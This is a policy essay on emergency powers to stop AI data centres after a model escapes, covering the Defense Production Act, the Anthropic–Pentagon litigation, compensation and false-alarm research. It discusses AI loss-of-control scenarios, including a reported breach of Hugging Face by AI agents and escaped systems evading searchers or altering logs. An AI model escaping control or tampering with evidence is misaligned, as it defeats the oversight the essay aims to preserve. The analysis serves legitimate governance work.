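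Suppose a data centre rents out 10,000 AI chips at $3 an hour each, and one tenant's model escapes. Officials order the whole centre idle for 30 days, then use it for government work for another 60. If every chip would otherwise have been rented, the idle month costs the owner $21.6 million in income, less perhaps $0.8 million saved on electricity. The prices are illustrative, but the example shows how idling a centre differs from using it for government work.

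| Government action | Illustrative value | What US law would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Idles the centre for 30 days | $20.8 million lost by the owner | Perhaps no payment, unless the shutdown law provides for it |
| Places priority orders for every chip for 60 days | $43.2 million in rent | Payment at normal rates under the DPA |
| Takes over the centre for 60 days | $43.2 million in rent, plus any lost customers | A law authorising the takeover, and compensation |
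| Takes ownership of the chips | $400 million at $40,000 a chip | A law authorising the taking, and the market price |

A president most needs a statute, and the government has to start paying, when it goes from idling the data centre to using it. But officials may not need to take the centre, because its owner loses almost $700,000 for each idle day and might accept a low-priced government contract just to reopen. A law that limits only formal requisition would not cover this kind of pressure.

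### Has one use of the Act led to another?

Critics say that each emergency control on hardware makes the next one easier to impose. Two administrations have already tried to apply the Defense Production Act (DPA) to AI, which gives some evidence about whether the critics are right.

The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to gather information about industry. Developers had to report large training runs, who held the resulting weights, and the results of safety tests. Critics objected that Biden was using the Act to regulate a commercial technology, when Congress had written it to help the government obtain supplies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

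Thirteen months later, the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act far more aggressively. Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models, but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used a meeting on February 24, 2026 to give Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

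Some experts told AP that such a use of the Defense Production Act would be unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of an order would depend on exactly what the government demanded. An order for models that Anthropic already sold would look fairly normal, though the company could argue that its usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale. An order to retrain a model to do things Anthropic had trained it to refuse would be a demand for a new product.

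No court had to decide, because the administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27, according to Lawfare. That afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

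#### What the courts ruled

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She found that the designation broke a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. She also noted that the government had contradicted itself, because using the DPA would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

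Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment for such a designation. Emil Michael, who now leads the White House task force's work on incident reporting, wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She held that the company hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and that a president who goes beyond a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer less when the government stops buying its products than when the government takes over its property.

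On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, 2–1, under a different procurement law. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority said that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse a military task. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic across the federal government.

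Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference between the rulings. The appeals court didn't dispute Lin's view that the statute she ruled on requires a bad motive, but held that the other statute doesn't. The dissenting judge thought both did. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

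#### What the two episodes say about precedent

The evidence that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act led to Hegseth's threat to use it is weak. Hegseth threatened to use a different part of the Act, and could have done so even if Biden had never issued his order. Neither administration requisitioned any hardware. But both treated a law about defence supplies as a way to control how companies handle AI, and Hegseth could use the threat as leverage without testing it in court.

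A government that abuses its powers can also lose them. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that turning the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind a strong Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). If she is right and officials misuse an emergency power over chips, Congress may not renew it when they need it.

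In that case, Anthropic also gave the court evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A shutdown order addressed to Anthropic would leave those copies running, so a plan that covers state-run systems must require the departments that run them to shut them down.

### Nationalization in the 2025 Senate bill

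The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for overseeing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Critics sometimes point to the word "nationalization", but the bill wouldn't nationalize anything, and Congress would need to pass another law before officials could take a company.

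The bill would require developers to give the department their code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill sets no rule for what happens to the weights afterwards. It also doesn't forbid the department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, from using the weights for other work.

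A government with a working copy of a model's weights has most of what it would gain by owning the model, even though the company keeps its own copy and legal title. The developer might still have a claim for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, but it found no taking where a company had submitted data knowing how the government might use it. A developer that handed over weights under a law with no limits on their use could have trouble arguing later that it had expected limits.

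### Hardware directions and requisition in Britain

In February 2026 British MPs debated whether ministers should be able to order companies to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities". David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding these words to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, mainly because of fears about Chinese espionage. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already covered such orders, and Chadwick withdrew his amendment (UK Parliament, *Clause 43*, 2026).

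Narayan was probably right about the wording, since the bill lists "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities" among the things a direction can require. A minister could give a direction only to a regulated organisation whose network had been compromised or was under threat of compromise, and only if the direction was necessary and proportionate for national security. When another MP asked about a wind farm fitted with switches that a foreign state could trigger, Narayan thought the power would broadly cover it. A large data centre that an AI system had broken into could meet the same test, so ministers might not need the special AI power that Alex Sobel later proposed.

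However, Narayan said the list is not exhaustive and ministers could impose other requirements that met the same test. He offered this as a way to deal with new threats, but it leaves open whether a minister could order a data centre to lend its machines to the government. Narayan expected ministers to consider the economic effect on the company and whether other means would work. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, warned that directions could interrupt business and cost companies a good deal. The MPs didn't discuss compensation.

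In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can provide for the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation". That property could include a data centre. But because each regulation must deal with some part of the emergency, ministers couldn't lawfully use one to supply chips to an unrelated military project. A court could also strike down a regulation that breached the Human Rights Act, which protects possessions, so a government that kept valuable chips without paying would have difficulty defending itself.

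### Developers' objections

Developers and their investors can object that the possibility of a taking makes data centres riskier to finance. Lenders expect years of steady rent, and even a short takeover could drive customers away. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute, but Lin attributed this to the injunction blocking the measures. Her explanation suggests that investors can tolerate the risk of government action if courts correct mistakes quickly, although one company in a booming industry is weak evidence.

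The threat may also affect companies that the government takes no action against. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to force compliance. Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic in the appeals court.

A developer can't easily move a finished data centre, but it can build the next one abroad, where an American order might not reach. This is a reason to keep emergency powers over hardware narrow, but a weaker reason to have none, because export controls give the US government some influence over where advanced chips go, and other governments can seize property too. British law, for example, already allows requisition without a guarantee of payment.

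The most important objection for safety is that these powers could encourage concealment. Managers would have even more reason to keep quiet about an escape if they could lose their chips as well as their service. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. An AI law could likewise forbid officials to take property on the basis of an incident report, while still letting them stop the system.

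### Does a power to stop make taking less likely?

Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that officials with a lawful way to stop a system have less excuse to seize it. A British case supports them. In 1916 the government took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London for military staff and claimed that, under the Crown's ancient powers, it had no legal duty to pay. In 1920 the House of Lords ruled that because Parliament had already passed a law that covered such takings and provided for compensation, the government couldn't rely on an older and vaguer power instead.

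The Anthropic dispute shows how this reply can fail. Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and when Lin struck down the designation under one, the designation under the other survived. The stricter law didn't restrain him much while a looser one was available. A narrow shutdown law could have the same weakness if officials could use it to stop a data centre and then use the DPA to claim the idle chips. A shutdown power makes officials less likely to take hardware only if the law also closes off these other routes.

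### Limits on using what officials have stopped

A drafter could put the main limits in one clause:

> Officials may stop a system, disable the hardware it runs on and require the preservation of evidence. They may not run the system for any other purpose, use the hardware, or take ownership of either. No other law permits such use while the order is in force or for one year afterwards. Officials may not require a sale, a licence or a change to a government contract as a condition of ending an order.

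If a president used the machines despite the clause, his legal authority would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The clause would also stop officials from exploiting an owner's daily losses to get a cheap contract. The ban should cover only the machines and models named in the order, because the government already buys computing from large cloud companies and couldn't stop for a year. Investigators may need to run the model to find out what went wrong, so the law should allow that, but only in an isolated facility under an independent inspector.

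If officials have good reason not to trust the company with the preserved weights, a court can appoint a custodian to hold an encrypted copy while the court keeps the key. The custodian should delete the copy once the investigation and any court case are over.

The government also needs a deadline for returning seized hardware. Without one, an agency could end an order on paper but keep the chips. Officials could have 48 hours after an order ends to release the machines, and perhaps 30 days to repair or replace anything they disabled.

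Compensation should depend on who caused the problem. In the example above, the data-centre owner did nothing wrong, so the government could pay its $20.8 million loss promptly and recover the money from the developer whose model escaped. If a court later found that officials had no grounds for the order, the government would bear that cost and also pay for the developer's losses. Officials might hesitate in a real emergency if the money came out of their agency's budget, so a central fund should pay.

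The military will want an exception to the ban on using stopped systems, since an escaped model may be the best hacking tool in the country. A broad exception would give the Pentagon a reason to favour a shutdown whenever a developer refused its terms. If the country needed the model for its defence, Congress could pass a separate law naming the system, the purpose and the price.

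## Official warnings, false alarms and public trust

Even a carefully limited power over data centres does little good if the people who receive an order doubt the warning behind it. The credibility objection is that false alarms will use up public trust, and that officials who prepare for a catastrophe will neglect the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and fake sexual images.

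Researchers have studied false alarms in public health and weather forecasting for decades, so they have a good deal of evidence on lost trust. They have less evidence on lost attention, and it is more recent.

### What is documented and what is still speculative

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so unauthorized action by AI agents is no longer speculative. But as of December, no one has observed a lasting and catastrophic loss of control. That would require a system to keep running after its developer tried to stop it, find machines to run on, evade the people searching for it and do enormous damage. The July breach didn't show that models could survive in a company's systems against a determined effort to remove them.

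The International AI Safety Report, published by a large international group of experts in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely such an event is. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face breach, so officials who quote its judgement should check whether it still holds.

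The disagreement extends to which AI risks matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). This order matters to anyone drafting emergency powers, because critics expect badly written ones to make the concentration of power worse.

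Experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave different answers when asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said that people rule it out as impossible. Another thought people were wrong to expect a rogue system, because the real danger was damage to society that accumulates slowly.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the academic literature, but the search covered only indexed journals and proceedings, and much of the technical work on AI agents appears elsewhere. The search also ended in September 2024, before the most important incidents.

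### Whether extinction talk serves the AI industry

Some critics think the warnings are a business strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives direct attention to dangers that don't exist yet, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it.

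Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them kept to it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks executives probably kept telling the story because they saw that it worked, and doubts that they agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting.

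The sequence fits his argument but doesn't prove it. Many of the people who signed the warnings were academics with no product to protect. Talk of catastrophe also led to a bill that much of the industry opposed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped draft the 2024 California bill, which would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it.

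The criticism is stronger when it is about who supplies the evidence. If a loss-of-control plan relies on developers to define the danger, run the tests and advise the minister, the public has good reason to suspect that the warnings serve the developers' interests. That suspicion would damage trust even if every warning were made in good faith. Evidence from outside evaluators would help, as would requiring officials to disclose which companies they consulted before issuing a warning.

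### Whether fear of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

*Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The editors assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), one version of this argument requires that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that the hype then draws effort away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. For example, the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

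In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about AI as an existential threat change what people worry about. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

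The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in one study they raised those ratings slightly. Participants in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't appear in the third and largest experiment.

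These experiments are good evidence against the claim that a frightening story makes people forget everyday harms. But reading five headlines once is very different from hearing official warnings for years, and the participants had no budgets to divide. *Nature*'s complaint is partly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the findings leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

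Institutions can narrow their interests, as Britain did when it decided that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. But that decision favoured security work in general, so it doesn't show what a loss-of-control plan would do. To find out, a government could publish how many staff and how much money it devotes to catastrophic risks and to present harms, then see whether the balance changes after it adopts a plan.

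### The 1976 swine flu programme

A famous false alarm in American public health began in February 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. More than 200 recruits caught a flu virus resembling the one that caused the deadly 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended preparing to vaccinate the whole country. President Ford announced the programme in March, with the polio scientists Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

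Sencer and Millar (2006), who worked on the programme, describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million. The pandemic never came, but doctors found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on December 16. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites estimates of about ten excess cases per million vaccinations, which would mean roughly 450 people.

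The next health secretary dismissed Sencer and commissioned a study from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor. In *Reflections*, a chapter of that study, they quote a television reporter who said the CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They were most struck that neither Sencer nor anyone above him seemed to have considered the risk to the agency's reputation. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it shows how informed people saw the damage but can't measure how many Americans stopped trusting the agency.

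Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer's main mistake was combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start soon, because they grew vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. The decision to inject people could have waited. Officials could have stored the vaccine and tied mass vaccination to a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One member of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested a stockpile.

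Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still defended the decision to go ahead. They had feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations, and argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer was defending his own record, but the argument is persuasive when a precaution costs only money, and less so when it can injure people, as the vaccine did.

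An AI plan can separate the same two decisions. Officials who see an early sign of trouble can tell data centres to test their isolation procedures and keep engineers on duty, with little lost if the sign proves false. Cutting off a service that hospitals use is more like the injections, so it needs stronger evidence that the danger is real.

### Repeated false alarms about tornadoes

The flu programme was a single dramatic mistake, so tornado warnings provide better evidence about what happens when false alarms are routine. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period.

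*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. After adjusting for other differences between tornadoes, it found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. But the study used casualty records, which can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

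For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of severe weather to learn how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, yet they didn't seem to know that their county had more. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the warnings in most areas were false. These findings are hard to reconcile with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers stop coming because they remember the earlier alarms. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

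A larger study found no such effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with county records. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have acted. However, according to Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022), a 2015 study linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service and a weaker intention to respond to hypothetical warnings.

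On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, but many people keep responding to a warning system even when most of its warnings are false. This offers planners only limited reassurance, because most people in Alabama know what a tornado can do, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. A mistaken shutdown could also lose a company its customers, which is more serious than the half hour or so a family might spend in the basement after a false tornado warning.

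### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu virus, known as swine flu. The virus spread around the world and, by a later estimate, killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. But it was much milder than planners had feared, and governments were left with large amounts of unused vaccine.

According to *Vaccine Narratives and Public Health*, the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, held the WHO responsible for promoting vaccination as the response. Two Canadian doctors, whose criticism was reported in the Australian magazine Inside Story, dismissed talk of a conspiracy with drug companies and instead blamed "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They said the WHO had stopped requiring a pandemic virus to be completely novel and to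 cause severe, widespread disease. Almost immediately, a virus appeared that met the new definition but not the old one.

The WHO denied that commercial interests had influenced its decisions. In 2011, an outside review chaired by Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, reported no evidence of malfeasance. But the reviewers faulted the WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently and for being slow to disclose its advisers' possible conflicts of interest.

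The Canadian doctors' complaint applies to AI too. If a plan requires officials to declare an emergency whenever a system escapes, however little harm it can do, the declaration would be based on spread and not severity. Officials could follow the plan correctly and still appear to have exaggerated the danger.

Official warnings can fail to persuade most of the public, as happened in France during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The government decided to buy 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of 65 million (*Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability of A/H1N1 Swine-Origin Influenza*). When Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues surveyed 2,253 adults that November, only 17% had received the vaccine or intended to (*Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population*, 2010).

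*Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) found through telephone surveys that 12% of French adults and 41% of Americans had taken the pandemic vaccine by the turn of the year. Habit explains part of the gap, because Americans were also more likely to take the ordinary flu vaccine. But in France fewer than half as many people took the pandemic vaccine as the ordinary one, while in the United States the two figures were close. The WHO's declaration was the same for both countries, so national habits and how each government ran its campaign must have mattered a great deal.

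*Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* reports that uptake of the seasonal flu vaccine began to fall in most high-risk groups the following winter, and suggests that the controversy may partly explain this.

People sometimes doubt a warning before it has proved false. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* reports that more than two-thirds of people in British surveys from the early stages of the pandemic thought the media were exaggerating. Those who thought so were less willing to be vaccinated and less likely to increase their handwashing. People could react the same way to the first official warning about an escaped AI system, even if no government had issued a false one before.

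### Why most alarms would be false

A detection system can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose an incident office receives 1,000 alerts a year, and two of them concern a real loss of control. Its staff flag 90% of the real events and 2% of the rest. In an average year they flag 1.8 real events and about 20 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the alerts they flag are real.

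The office then has a separate team examine each flagged alert. This team passes 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, which leaves 1.71 true alarms and about one false alarm a year. About 63% of the remaining alarms are true. The effect is easier to see over ten years:

| Stage | Real events | Harmless events | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts received | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
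| Flagged by the first check | 18 | About 200 | 8% |
| Passed by the second check | About 17 | About 10 | 63% |

This improvement means the office misses about three of the 20 real events, two at the first check and one at the second. It also responds later, and the delay could matter more than the missed events if a system is spreading. The office should therefore take small, reversible steps after the first check, such as slowing the model, and wait for the second before warning the public.

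The calculation assumes that the two teams make their mistakes independently. But they might read the same logs or use the same AI model to interpret them, and then a harmless event that fooled one team would probably fool the other. If the second team confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only about 15% of the final alarms would be true. The second team should therefore use different evidence, such as a data centre's network records, instead of relying on the developer's account and logs, which an escaped system might have altered.

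Nobody knows how often real events happen either. If a true loss of control happened once in five years instead of twice a year, the share of alarms that are true after both checks would again be about 15%. Officials who have never seen a true alarm can't estimate this share from experience, so they shouldn't promise the public that their warnings will usually be right.

### Plans that reassure without working

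Officials can also lose trust by claiming too much control. The American sociologist Lee Clarke described this danger in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which calls disaster plans "fantasy documents" when organisations write them for events they have little idea how to manage. These plans lead regulators and the public to believe that someone is in charge, and the people who write them often believe it too. The plans tend to compare the event to something familiar, as when American civil defence planners treated nuclear war as a larger version of the disasters they already knew.

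The oil companies that shipped crude from Alaska had a plan for a very large spill in Prince William Sound. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was unloaded and awaiting repairs. The companies had promised in the plan to respond within about five hours, but the barge reached the tanker about 14 hours after the accident. Before the spill, the plan had helped to convince people that the shipments were safe.

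A loss-of-control plan could do the same for AI. A government might allow a risky system to operate because a plan exists to shut it down, though nobody has shown that the shutdown would work. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers resemble the trading halts on stock exchanges, but an exchange knows where its trades take place, while officials may not know where every copy of a model is running. A plan that relied on Anthropic to shut down the Claude models running inside the Pentagon would already be unrealistic.

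Critics who worry about false alarms want officials to say less about the danger, while Clarke's work suggests that officials should be more open about the limits of the plan. They could list the events it can't handle, such as copies running on private machines abroad. Inspectors could also hold drills without warning the staff and publish how long each step took, since failing a drill in public is embarrassing but less damaging than failing in a real emergency.

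### How officials can speak about the danger

Stating a probability tells the public how confident officials are and makes the officials explain themselves to one another. In 1976 Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that Ford then had no reason to reconsider as the months passed without new cases, because a pandemic of unknown probability was still possible.

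Weather research suggests that the public can understand probabilities in warnings. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which stating the chance of a tornado improved people's understanding and raised their trust, compared with the standard warning.

Forecasters, however, have records of thousands of storms, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. A figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe this year would be a guess that looked precise. Officials can more usefully put numbers on narrow questions, such as how likely it is that copies of a model remain on other machines, and give a range where their advisers disagree. If the advisers won't give numbers, officials can ask what evidence would change their advice and what they would then recommend, and should include the answer in the warning.

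Tiered alerts let officials warn people without declaring an emergency each time, provided each tier calls for someone to act. The United States introduced a colour-coded scale for terrorist threats in 2002. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and the government replaced the scale in 2011 with specific alerts that expire. AI alerts could likewise have an end date. Officials should also report separately how far a system has spread and how much harm it could do, which would avoid the confusion of the 2009 flu pandemic.

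It also matters who gives the warning. Sencer and Millar concluded that the flu programme was harder to change or stop because it had become a presidential initiative. They recommended regular briefings by people with scientific knowledge of the problem. A president may still have to announce a shutdown, but engineers should explain the evidence and be free to say later that they were wrong.

Governments are poor at telling people that a warning was false, and why. When Trainor and colleagues wrote, the National Weather Service had no system for doing this after tornado warnings. Their interviews suggest that the reasons matter. About 41% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% thought of it as a warning with no good basis. An incident office could publish a correction within 30 days of each false alarm, including the evidence it had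 when it issued the warning. It could also publish a yearly count of true alarms, false alarms and missed events.

Officials lose less credibility if their preparations are useful even when no AI system ever escapes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. A hospital that has practised working for a day without its AI software will cope better with that kind of failure. An up-to-date list of data-centre engineers also helps in a cyberattack.

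The incident office could also take reports of fraud, discrimination and other harms that AI already causes, which would partly answer the complaint about distraction. These reports would need a separate queue. In a shared one, at the error rate in the example above, 100,000 of them a year would add about 2,000 false alarms to the search for an escaped system.
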